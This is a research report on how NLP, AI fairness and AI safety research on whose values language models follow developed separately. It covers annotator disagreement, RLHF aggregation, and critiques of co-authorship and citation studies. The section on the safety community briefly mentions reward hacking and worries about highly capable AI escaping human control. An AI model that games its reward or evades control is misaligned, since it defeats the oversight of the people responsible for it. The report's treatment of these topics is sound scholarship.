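# Research on Plural Values in NLP, AI Fairness and AI Safety: How Separately It Developed, and What That Cost

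## Three research communities and one question about values

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from text and then from people its developer asks to judge its answers. Those people disagree about things like whether a joke is insulting or how bluntly to answer a medical question. The developer usually releases one model to everybody, so somebody has to decide whose judgment it should follow. Researchers in three fields have worked on that decision since about 2015. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. The fairness community studies bias, accountability and social harm from AI. The safety community studies how to keep highly capable AI systems under control and doing what people intend.

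In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, asked "what—or whose—values AI systems ought to align with". He divided the problem into a technical part, how to build values into a system, and a normative part, which values to build in. He doubted that engineers could finish the technical part first and add the values later, because the method used makes some values easier to build in than others. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible, suits moral theories that maximise a total, such as utilitarianism. It suits rights less well, because they are hard to add up. Learning values from people's behaviour also involves a normative choice, since someone must decide whose behaviour to use and whether to exclude sociopaths.

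Gabriel argued that even if someone found the true moral theory, other people would still reasonably reject it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He concluded that we need a fair way to choose principles, and considered three: a worldwide consensus on human rights, principles that people would accept without knowing their own place in society, and voting or other methods of social choice. These are ideas from political philosophy about whole societies, whereas developers mostly encounter the problem when they work with spreadsheets of ratings.

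### One comment and ten raters

Suppose a company is training a program to flag offensive comments. It asks ten people, called annotators, about a comment containing a word that some people hear as a slur and others use affectionately about themselves. Seven say the comment is fine and three say it is offensive. Each answer is an annotation, but the program is trained on one label per comment, so the company takes the majority answer and records the comment as "not offensive" in the training data. If it had asked for a score from 1 to 5, and seven people had answered 1 and three had answered 5, it would have recorded the mean, 2.2, a score none of them gave.

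Aggregation turns many judgments into one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, call it the longstanding paradigm of data labelling, in which researchers treat annotators as imprecise instruments for measuring a single true label. A vote of seven to three then produces the same label as a vote of ten to nil. Fleisig and colleagues also describe how this leads practitioners to confuse statistical bias with prejudice or carelessness. An annotator whose answers lie far from the average is statistically biased, but she may belong to the group a comment is about and understand it better than the other annotators do.

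Aggregation is useful, though, because some annotators click at random and a majority vote usually outvotes them. On a single comment, three random clickers look just like three people who share a point of view. Over hundreds of comments, the like-minded three will keep agreeing with one another, and this pattern is visible if the dataset records who gave each judgment. Perspectivism, the approach in NLP that keeps each annotator's judgment instead of reducing them all to one correct label, uses this annotator-level data.

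Chatbots learn from ratings through a longer process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). Suppose a user pastes the same comment into a chatbot and asks whether a moderator should delete it. The model drafts reply A, which recommends deleting the comment, and reply B, which recommends leaving it up. The developer asks the ten people which reply is better, and seven choose B. The developer asks for a comparison because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, people cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two they prefer.

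The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to score every reply so that differences in score predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is B's score minus A's. If seven in ten raters prefer B, d is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The scores still reflect this split, but not which raters were on which side. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give A or B, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best strategy is to give B 70 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the odds in favour of B become (7/3)^10, roughly 4,800 to 1, so users will almost never see the reply that three in ten raters preferred.

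A single score also hides differences within one person. Annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, considered whether replies were helpful, honest and harmless, and training merged these judgments into one signal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that RLHF treats a deep moral commitment the same as a surface preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) asks whether annotators' responses are preferences at all, a question that comes before how to combine them.

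### How each community arrived

NLP researchers approached the problem of the ten raters as a question about truth and hardly considered values. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed. One sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease in patients with kidney failure, and the workers split over whether it described a cause or a side effect. Most experts could not tell either. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement was "not noise but signal", often a sign of a vague sentence or a poorly defined category. They collected about 15 answers per sentence and kept them all, at a time when most examples in a dataset, often more than 90 per cent, were seen by only one annotator. They also measured how far each worker agreed with the others, and marked down only those who repeatedly disagreed with the crowd and agreed with nobody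 else. Fleisig and colleagues credit Valerio Basile and co-authors with naming the subsequent "perspectivist turn" in 2021.

Cross-cultural NLP, which studies how models represent and serve different cultures, developed alongside this work, mostly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). It began with the concern that a system can handle a language and still fail the people who speak it. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of beer reviews, which are often used to test programs that detect sentiment. Such reviews mean little where nobody drinks beer, and may offend where religion forbids alcohol. Two years later, *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) could survey more than 90 papers on culture in language models.

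The fairness community began by studying systems already in use that treated some groups worse than others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists cases from criminal justice, policing, healthcare, welfare, mortgage lending and employment. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a typical early paper, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs separately on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women and men. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, cite it for the harm that demographically unrepresentative training data can do. Researchers in this tradition, who meet at the FAccT and AIES conferences, would want to know who hired the ten annotators and who is harmed when the label is wrong. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write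 that ethics research frames alignment as a problem of justice, while safety research frames it as a problem of control.

Safety researchers began with concerns about AI systems that did not yet exist. The writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that an AI far more capable than people might escape their control, with catastrophic results. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) translated this concern into five technical problems, including reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers meant, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. None of the five is about people disagreeing with one another. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" dates from about the same year and came from the same circle. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observed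 that most technical discussion of alignment still assumed one person and one agent. RLHF made that assumption harder to keep. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that human comparisons could train an agent without an explicit reward function. Once laboratories applied the method to chatbots, safety researchers were working with many annotators who disagreed, as NLP researchers had been for years.

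These boundaries are approximate. Gabriel's 2020 article draws on safety researchers for reward hacking and on fairness researchers for biased parole algorithms. Roytburg and Miller sorted 4,564 authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51 per cent matched terms from both safety and "ethics", a broader category that includes fairness. The bar for matching both was low, since a single keyword from the other list was enough to make an author "mixed". However, 83 per cent of collaborations in the same network were between authors of the same kind. The sorting also had no separate category for cross-cultural NLP.

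### Three things called pluralism

"Pluralism" is a common word in this research, where it refers to three facts that can occur separately. In moral philosophy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines value pluralism as the view that there are several distinct values which do not reduce to one another or to some supervalue. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, held that liberty can clash with equality, or mercy with justice, without anyone having misunderstood either value. He also held that there is no "common currency" for measuring one against the other, a phrase quoted in the encyclopedia's *Isaiah Berlin*. The entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career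 would have to be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the two are not equal either.

That example involves no disagreement between people. Similarly, a single annotator can think the comment cruel and also think that deleting it silences someone. A pluralist can accept her choosing one reply. Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, notes that pluralists can rank incommensurable values provisionally, though doing so involves a real loss. Berlin denied that a single scale underlies all such choices, and a reward model is such a scale. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), keeping several objectives separate only postpones the difficulty, because the system must finally take one action, and that requires a weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision.

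Disagreement between people is a different matter. John Rawls called it the "fact of reasonable pluralism", but Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, considered this use of "pluralism" misleading. All ten annotators might believe in one supreme value, such as happiness, and still disagree about whether deleting the comment promotes it. Or all ten might vote to delete it, each feeling that something worthwhile had been lost. A majority vote settles the disagreement in the first case but does not address the loss in the second.

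Cultures differ as groups, and in habits and beliefs as well as values. Yumatle warns against confusing the relativist view that cultures have no common measure with Berlin's pluralist view that values have none, wherever people hold them. Researchers who study cultural alignment compare a model's answers with the values recorded for a country or cultural group. A model could match a country's average on every question, but its answers could still conflict with the views of the three dissenters if they belong to a minority there. Hershcovich and colleagues recognized this difficulty and offered no simple solution. They wanted NLP to respect each culture's values and also protect the people whom some of those values hurt.

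Pluralistic alignment is the work, since about 2024, on making AI systems represent or serve people with differing values. Papers in this area tend to invoke all of this at once. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites Berlin, Rawls and Raz in a single sentence, then defines three kinds of pluralistic model, each a way of representing a range of answers, perspectives or populations. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) adds that varied outputs can still rest on fixed categories. In the example, the company asked ten people whether the comment was offensive, but not whether that was the right question.

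### What counts as a rediscovery

In this report, a result is a rediscovery if it makes the same claim in substance as an earlier result from another community and does not cite the earlier work. Each result is dated by its first public version, because preprints often precede conference papers by months. Two claims are the same in substance if someone who already accepted the earlier one would learn little from the later one beyond new vocabulary.

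Problems that share only a theme are merely analogous. Roytburg and Miller pair fairness research on transparency with safety research on interpretability because both deal with opaque models. But explaining a refused loan to the applicant and tracing the mechanism inside a network are different jobs, and doing one does not accomplish the other. Acknowledged borrowing fails the test for another reason. Sorensen and colleagues complain that RLHF treats human variation "as noise instead of signal", which is nearly the phrase Aroyo and Welty used nine years earlier. Sorensen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Aroyo and co-authors for the point, so they knew and credited a source for the idea.

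A missing citation does not prove that the later author worked independently. The American philosopher Sterling Lamprecht set out ethical pluralism under that name in 1920 and 1921. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berlin's ideas and wording are so similar that it is "difficult to believe" Lamprecht did not influence him. Rediscovery in this sense therefore describes only the published record and leaves open what the later authors had read.

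### Dates, 2015 to 2026

By 2026 a single paper could cite work from all three communities. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites Aroyo and Welty's article, the 2017 paper on RLHF, and a study of the values encoded in machine-learning research. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research from seven venues, including ACL, FAccT, AIES and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

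| Year | Work | Community |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Aroyo and Welty on annotator disagreement | NLP |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Safety |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues on learning from human comparisons | Safety |
| 2018 | *Gender Shades* | Fairness |
| 2020 | Gabriel on whose values to align with | Safety and fairness |
| 2021 | Basile and co-authors name the perspectivist turn | NLP |
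| 2022 | Hershcovich and colleagues on cross-cultural NLP | NLP |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Safety |
| 2024 | Sorensen and colleagues on pluralistic alignment | NLP and safety |
| 2025 | Roytburg and Miller on co-authorship | Safety and fairness |
| 2026 | Munir and colleagues on annotation practice | NLP and fairness |

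## Co-authorship and cross-reference counts

By 2026 two studies had tried to measure the separation between safety research and ethics research. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted how often papers in one field discuss the other. Both found a wide separation, but their headline figures depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher and what counts as contact.

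### Sorting papers and people by keyword

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve venues: four in machine learning, five in NLP, and FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Among 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41 and 56 per cent. To remove the false positives, they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether each of the almost 12,000 remaining papers was mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

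Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but 0.925 is exactly 111 divided by 120, so the figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, which is still high, rather than kappa.

The papers' labels again came from the keywords. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so three safety words and one ethics word give 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were labelled "pure safety", the 2,959 that scored 0 "pure ethics", and the 609 in between "mixed". An author's score was calculated in the same way from all their papers together.

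The safety list includes "human feedback", while the ethics list includes "hate speech" and "content moderation", so a paper on training a reward model to handle the disputed comment from the previous section would probably be classified as mixed. The safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in abstracts on any subject. Neither list has a term for culture, pluralism or disagreement among annotators.

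This matters for interpreting the share of authors classified as mixed, which is 51 per cent among those with two or more papers. Among authors with a single paper it is 9 per cent, about the same as the share of papers classified as mixed. The more a person publishes, the more likely they are to get this label. Half of the established researchers may work on both sides, or the keywords may be too loose to tell the sides apart. The count is consistent with both explanations, and neither fits well with the idea of two completely separate communities.

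### Homophily in a network of six people

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev, Ella and Finn work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three ties. Dev has written with Ella, and Ella with Finn, which makes two more. Chloe has written with Dev, which makes one tie between the groups. Five of the six ties are within a group, so homophily is 83.3 per cent, close to the 83.1 per cent in the real network.

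Four ties involve a safety researcher, and three of them (75 per cent) are internal. Three ties involve an ethics researcher, and two of them (67 per cent) are internal. The overall figure is higher than both because the tie between Chloe and Dev is included in both communities' figures but counted only once in the total. Roytburg and Miller's figures follow the same pattern, with 73.5 per cent for safety, 68.2 per cent for ethics and 83.1 per cent overall. For every tie between the communities, their percentages imply 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties inside safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 inside ethics. The overall share is then 4.92/5.92, which matches the reported 83.1 per cent.

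The three numbers are consistent and well above chance. If people ignored field when choosing co-authors, and the two communities were equal in size, about half of all ties would be internal, and about a third of the ties involving a given community would be internal to it.

The tie between Chloe and Dev is a bigger problem, because it couldn't exist under the published rules. Every paper in the dataset matches at least one keyword. If their joint paper matches a safety keyword, Dev is no longer a pure ethics author, and if it matches an ethics keyword, Chloe is no longer a pure safety author. Two pure authors from opposite sides therefore can't share a tie, and a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of 100 per cent. To get 83.1 per cent, Roytburg and Miller must have sorted people in some further way, most likely by assigning mixed authors to the side they lean towards, but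 they don't describe this step. The collaborations behind the figure can't all be between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as they claim.

Joint papers also inflate the result, because co-authors share the keywords that decide their labels. Two people whose only two papers were joint ones will get identical scores, however broad their interests. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with 1,000 versions with the labels shuffled among authors, and found far more homophily in the real one. But shuffling also separates co-authors from their shared keywords, so a gap would appear even if nobody cared which field a collaborator came from. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the gap this explains.

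Their second network is more reliable. It links papers that share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own text. Homophily is 71.2 per cent overall, 46.5 per cent for safety and 61.6 per cent for ethics. Papers still cluster when compared with the same rough benchmarks of a half and a third, but less strongly. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few people who publish on both sides. When they removed the 400 best-connected papers, the safety figure rose to 62.0 per cent and the ethics figure fell to 56.7 per cent.

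### Bridges and distances

In the toy network, Ana can reach Finn only through Chloe, Dev and Ella. Roytburg and Miller looked for such go-betweens in the real one and found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. They conclude that exchange depends on a small elite. With shuffled labels, however, the same 1 per cent still carry 52.9 per cent of the paths. Most of the concentration comes from the fact that a few people in any co-authorship network write with a great many others, and only about five points have anything to do with the divide. For the top 5 per cent of authors, the figures are 88.1 and 86.4. (The abstract credits these bridges to 5 per cent of papers, although the results count authors.)

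They also removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the top 1 per cent's share of paths fell to zero. They take this as a sign of extreme fragility, but the share also fell to zero in both of their randomised networks.

The distances are more persuasive, though the effect is modest. Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent in a randomly labelled network.

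| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five co-authorship steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to have a path to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the likelihood of a path differs by one percentage point between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Part of the apparent distance between the fields comes from ethics researchers having sparse connections to everyone, including one another.

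None of these counts measures whether researchers read each other's work. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that their result is "not necessarily a complete lack of intellectual cross-pollination". Researchers can follow each other's work for years without writing together. A co-authorship network also can't show when researchers have rediscovered existing work, because it contains no citations.

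### Who counts as a safety researcher

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, laboratory reports and forums, where much of the safety community publishes, so their safety group covers only part of that community. An independent check suggests that it is mostly not the part people have in mind when they argue about the divide. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Serena Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and matched 4,317 of them to papers in Roytburg and Miller's data. Of the matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had filed under ethics, 85.8 per cent were classified as ethics or safety in *Whose Safety?*, compared with only 36.9 per cent of those they had filed under safety.

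The rest of those safety papers split about evenly between two classes, one for reliability and explainability and one for general machine learning. The classifications differ because Roytburg and Miller count robustness to noisy data and similar engineering work as safety, whereas Silva restricts safety to the alignment, misuse and control of highly capable systems. Agreement was 96.6 per cent on papers from FAccT and 37.3 per cent on papers from NeurIPS. A lack of co-authorship between specialists in noisy data and fairness researchers would therefore be weak evidence about whether people who work on alignment write with fairness researchers.

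The fields still look separate under Silva's narrower definition. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences in the sample, whereas about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at machine-learning and NLP venues. Only 8.8 per cent of safety abstracts used ethics vocabulary for the harm they addressed, and eight abstracts mentioned race. Silva acknowledges that the definitions classed most work on social bias as ethics from the start, so the classes themselves prove little about separation. The vocabulary count is independent of those classes. Within safety, 2 per cent of interpretability abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 17 per cent of those on alignment training.

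The gap between the fields disappears if a study defines AI safety broadly enough. *AI safety* (2020), an early bibliometric survey, searched for AI ethics, fairness and value alignment as subfields of safety.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their two collections by source rather than by keyword. The ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT since 2018. The safety collection contains 1,780 papers and combines an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. It therefore includes preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out.

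They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tension between the two fields. Integration is how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. They counted scores of 3 and above as high, and the combinations of high and low scores gave four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
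| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

In radical confrontation, a paper rejects the other field's framing. One ethics paper, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave unnamed, dismisses worries about losing control of AI as "an extremely premature set of concerns". In compartmentalized coexistence, a paper takes up the concerns of both fields but doesn't examine how they conflict. In critical bridging, a paper works through the disagreements and looks for problems the fields can share. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) later uses this scheme to describe how the two fields deal with each other.

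Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. In a separate count, 75 per cent of ethics papers never mention safety, and 60 per cent of safety papers never mention ethics. Among the papers that do mention the other field, ethics papers are more likely to attack it, with 5.5 per cent classed as radical confrontation against 0.9 per cent of safety papers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores after reading each paper's title, abstract and, where it could, full text. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. Agreement was mediocre, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa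 to 0.68 and 0.62. Because they had seen the model's reasons by then, the lower figures better indicate how reliably two independent readers would sort these papers.

The check on disengaged papers was also limited, covering only 100 of more than 3,300. Each misfiled paper in the sample would imply about 34 in the whole collection, equal to a fifth of all the papers in the rare modes. If a few per cent were misfiled, disengagement would still be above 90 per cent, but the number of papers that bridge or confront could double.

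Defining disengagement is a separate difficulty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a "deliberate refusal to engage", but a classifier can't detect a refusal. They instruct the model not to count overlap of topic as engagement. An ethics paper that studies RLHF, which is their example, gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses safety as a field. Suppose a FAccT paper showed that reward models hide the views of the three raters who found the comment offensive. It would be using a safety method on a problem that safety researchers share, but the classifier would very probably count it as disengaged.

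Some of the safety papers had little reason to mention ethics. The 35 sources include Google Research and Meta, and the most common risk in the safety collection, found in 282 papers, is "suboptimal modeling choices". So the 95.4 per cent figure is evidence that researchers seldom write about the relationship between the fields, but not that they seldom use each other's ideas. The share of papers that never refer to the other field is a closer measure of whether they do, and it is much lower, at 60 and 75 per cent.

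### Value alignment as the meeting place

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recorded which risks and remedies each paper addressed, and the separation looks different on this measure. Two of their categories cover this report's subject. "Normative and moral reasoning", from the ethics side, includes eliciting people's preferences and understanding conflicts of value. "Reward modelling and learning", from the safety side, includes RLHF.

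| Category | Critical bridging | Radical confrontation | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative and moral reasoning | 30.51% | 31.25% | 9.87% |
| Reward modelling and learning | 25.42% | 37.50% | 10.14% |

Papers that engage with the other field are about three times as likely to be about values as papers that don't. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that value alignment is "where the two fields meet most directly". By contrast, none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confronting papers deal with robustness and adversarial attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

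This is the best evidence against a simple story of two fields ignoring each other, and it concerns the topic where that story would matter most for this report. The overlap makes sense, because a safety researcher who trains a reward model needs to know whose preferences to use, and an ethics researcher who asks whose values a chatbot embodies will soon need to consider the reward model. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, bridging papers typically apply a safety method to such an ethical question. Confronting papers object to doing so, for instance by doubting that anyone can aggregate contested values into a single target. Some of the contact between the fields is therefore disagreement, but researchers who dispute the other side's work in print have at least read some of it.

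The percentages are based on only 18 bridging and 10 confronting papers on normative reasoning, and 15 bridging and 12 confronting papers on reward modelling. After correction for multiple comparisons, the clearest differences are in normative reasoning among bridging papers (p = .001) and in reward modelling among confronting papers (p = .004). One author assigned all the categories from titles and abstracts, with no second coder.

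The percentages give the share of engaged papers that are about values, but the share of values papers that are engaged is much lower. The two fields engage with each other most on value alignment, yet about 333 papers on normative reasoning and 342 on reward modelling don't engage with the other field. Fewer than 8 per cent of papers on either subject do, which is roughly three times the 2.6 per cent rate for the whole collection.

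A second analysis supports the overlap, since value alignment is a common theme in all three rare modes, but the pattern is less clear. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, coded the themes of the 163 papers in these modes, and no human checked its coding. It found misalignment between human and AI values in 42 per cent of the coexistence papers, which combine the two fields' concerns without discussing their differences, compared with 38 per cent of the confronting papers and 34 per cent of the bridging ones.

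The two fields' writing has also become more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted titles and abstracts into numerical representations of meaning and found that the average similarity between the two collections was rising, mainly because safety papers were moving towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

### Plural values in neither count

Neither study isolates research on plural values, and both handle cross-cultural NLP badly. Roytburg and Miller searched the NLP conferences, which supplied a third of their final papers. But they would include a study of how well a model knows Indonesian customs only if it also matched a keyword on one of their two lists. Mentioning stereotyping, for example, would class it as ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics collection contains no ACL papers, so it includes cultural work only when researchers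 published it at FAccT or AIES.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's appendix tables list 95 papers on neglect of pluralistic morality, 26 on moral variation across cultures, 36 on unfair aggregation of preferences or opinions, and 24 on learning rewards from several stakeholders or agents. A paper can appear under up to three headings, so adding these figures could count some papers more than once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't report the modes of engagement for any of these small groups, but someone could work them out from the annotated data they have released.

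Their examples suggest the result would be untidy. *ValuesRAG* (2025), by Seo, Yuan and Bu, presents a method for improving a model's cultural alignment and is among the disengaged papers. A 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, who asked members of the public to deliberate on how a language model should behave, is a case of compartmentalized coexistence. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), a case of critical bridging, Varshney argues that values should come from the communities where a model will be used. All three papers concern whose values a model should follow, but they fall into three of the four modes.

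Several reviews have collected papers on values or alignment, but they classify the papers' contents and do not count links between communities. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined how 100 commonly cited papers define value. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) mainly covers the ACL community and warns that neighbouring communities may understand alignment differently. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) has the most promising collection for counting such links. The collection runs to 14 October 2026 and draws on machine-learning, NLP and AAAI proceedings as well as preprints. Its search terms include "pluralistic alignment", "heterogeneous preferences" and "cultural preference alignment".

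A network count on that collection would be useful, but it would miss earlier NLP results that everyone overlooked, which are the ones a search for rediscoveries most needs to find. The listed search terms don't include annotator disagreement or perspectivism, so older NLP work on the same problem would enter mostly through citation tracing, where reviewers follow references backwards and forwards from papers they already have. Citation tracing finds only work that cites, or is cited by, a paper in the collection.

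*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) measured citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision from 2015 to 2024. Papers in each field cited their own field between 2.1 and 2.7 times as often as they would if discipline had no effect on citations, and NLP was the most isolated of the three. These figures cover every topic, so they can't show whether researchers on plural values cite other fields more or less than their colleagues do. They do suggest that not all of the separation comes from the quarrel between safety and ethics. An NLP researcher who studies annotators and a machine-learning researcher who trains reward models work in disciplines that under-cite each other, whatever either of them thinks about existential risk.

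## Which papers cited which, and where each community met

Reference lists can be used to trace one idea from annotation research into alignment research, at least for a few papers. Counts of whole fields can't be used this way, though they can show that two groups of researchers rarely write together. The twelve papers compared here are a small, hand-picked sample of well-known work on whose judgments or values a model should follow. Another dozen could easily give different proportions, so the individual links and gaps are more informative than the totals.

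### Twelve papers

Three of the papers deal with annotators who disagree. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) trained a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) let a developer choose a jury of annotators, and a model then predicted the jurors' votes. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argued that disagreement matters at every stage of machine learning, from collecting data to testing the model.

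Two papers deal with culture: the survey by Hershcovich and colleagues, and *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* by Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022). One other comes from the fairness side, a 2022 paper on human rights and AI by Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Iason Gabriel.

The other six are about alignment: Gabriel's 2020 article; a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic on training an assistant with RLHF; a 2023 Anthropic study by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*; a 2023 survey of RLHF's problems by Stephen Casper and colleagues; a 2023 paper on hidden context in RLHF by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell; and the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues.

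For each of seven papers, the table lists only those of the other eleven that had already appeared. The remaining five are included only as works that the seven could have cited.

| Citing paper | First version | Cites | Does not cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues | October 2021 | – | Gabriel |
| Gordon and colleagues | February 2022 | Davani | Gabriel |
| Hershcovich and colleagues | March 2022 | Davani, Gordon | Gabriel |
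| Arora and colleagues | March 2022 | Hershcovich | Gabriel, Davani, Gordon |
| Plank | November 2022 | Davani, Gordon, Hershcovich | Gabriel, Arora, Bai, Prabhakaran |
| Durmus and colleagues | June 2023 | Gabriel, Davani, Gordon, Arora, Bai, Prabhakaran | Hershcovich, Plank |
| Sorensen and colleagues | February 2024 | Gabriel, Gordon, Bai, Durmus, Casper, Siththaranjan | Davani, Hershcovich, Arora, Plank, Prabhakaran |

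Of the 36 possible citations between papers in the sample, 19 exist. The alignment papers cite every earlier alignment paper in the sample (7 of 7), and the annotation and culture papers cite one another in 7 of 10 possible cases. The alignment papers cite annotation or culture papers in 4 of 10 possible cases, but the annotation and culture papers never cite the alignment papers (0 of 6). The human-rights paper has one of three possible citations.

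### What the zero hides

Five of those six missing links are to Gabriel's article, which appeared in a philosophy journal. The result would be different if the sample included other alignment papers. Both Hershcovich and colleagues and Arora and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison on adapting language models to society by training them on datasets that target particular values. Arora and colleagues also cite *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

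They also object to this line of work. Some cultural values harm part of the society that holds them, they write, so aligning models with human values is not always as good an idea as it may first look. Their example is a high score for "masculinity" on a well-known scale of national cultures, which they connect with misogynistic language. They recommend auditing a model with its intended use in mind. So by 2022 culture researchers were reading some alignment research and disagreeing with it in print, though the table does not show this.

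The annotation and culture papers also address Gabriel's question without citing him. Hershcovich and colleagues call it essential to ask "which values should prevail in each case". Gordon and colleagues ask whose voices and labels an algorithm learns to imitate. Neither is a rediscovery in this report's sense, because each shares a question with Gabriel but not a result. Gordon and colleagues had also found political theory through other work, citing Iyad Rahwan's 2018 proposal for an "algorithmic social contract" and WeBuildAI, a 2019 system that let the people affected by an algorithm take part in designing it.

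Links to fairness research are much easier to find. Hershcovich and colleagues cite three papers from FAccT, one from AIES and one from the workshop series that preceded FAccT. Gordon and colleagues cite standard technical papers on fairness, including *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). These lists suggest that cross-cultural NLP was never very far from the fairness community, and that both kinds of NLP research were further from alignment.

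### How much a citation carries

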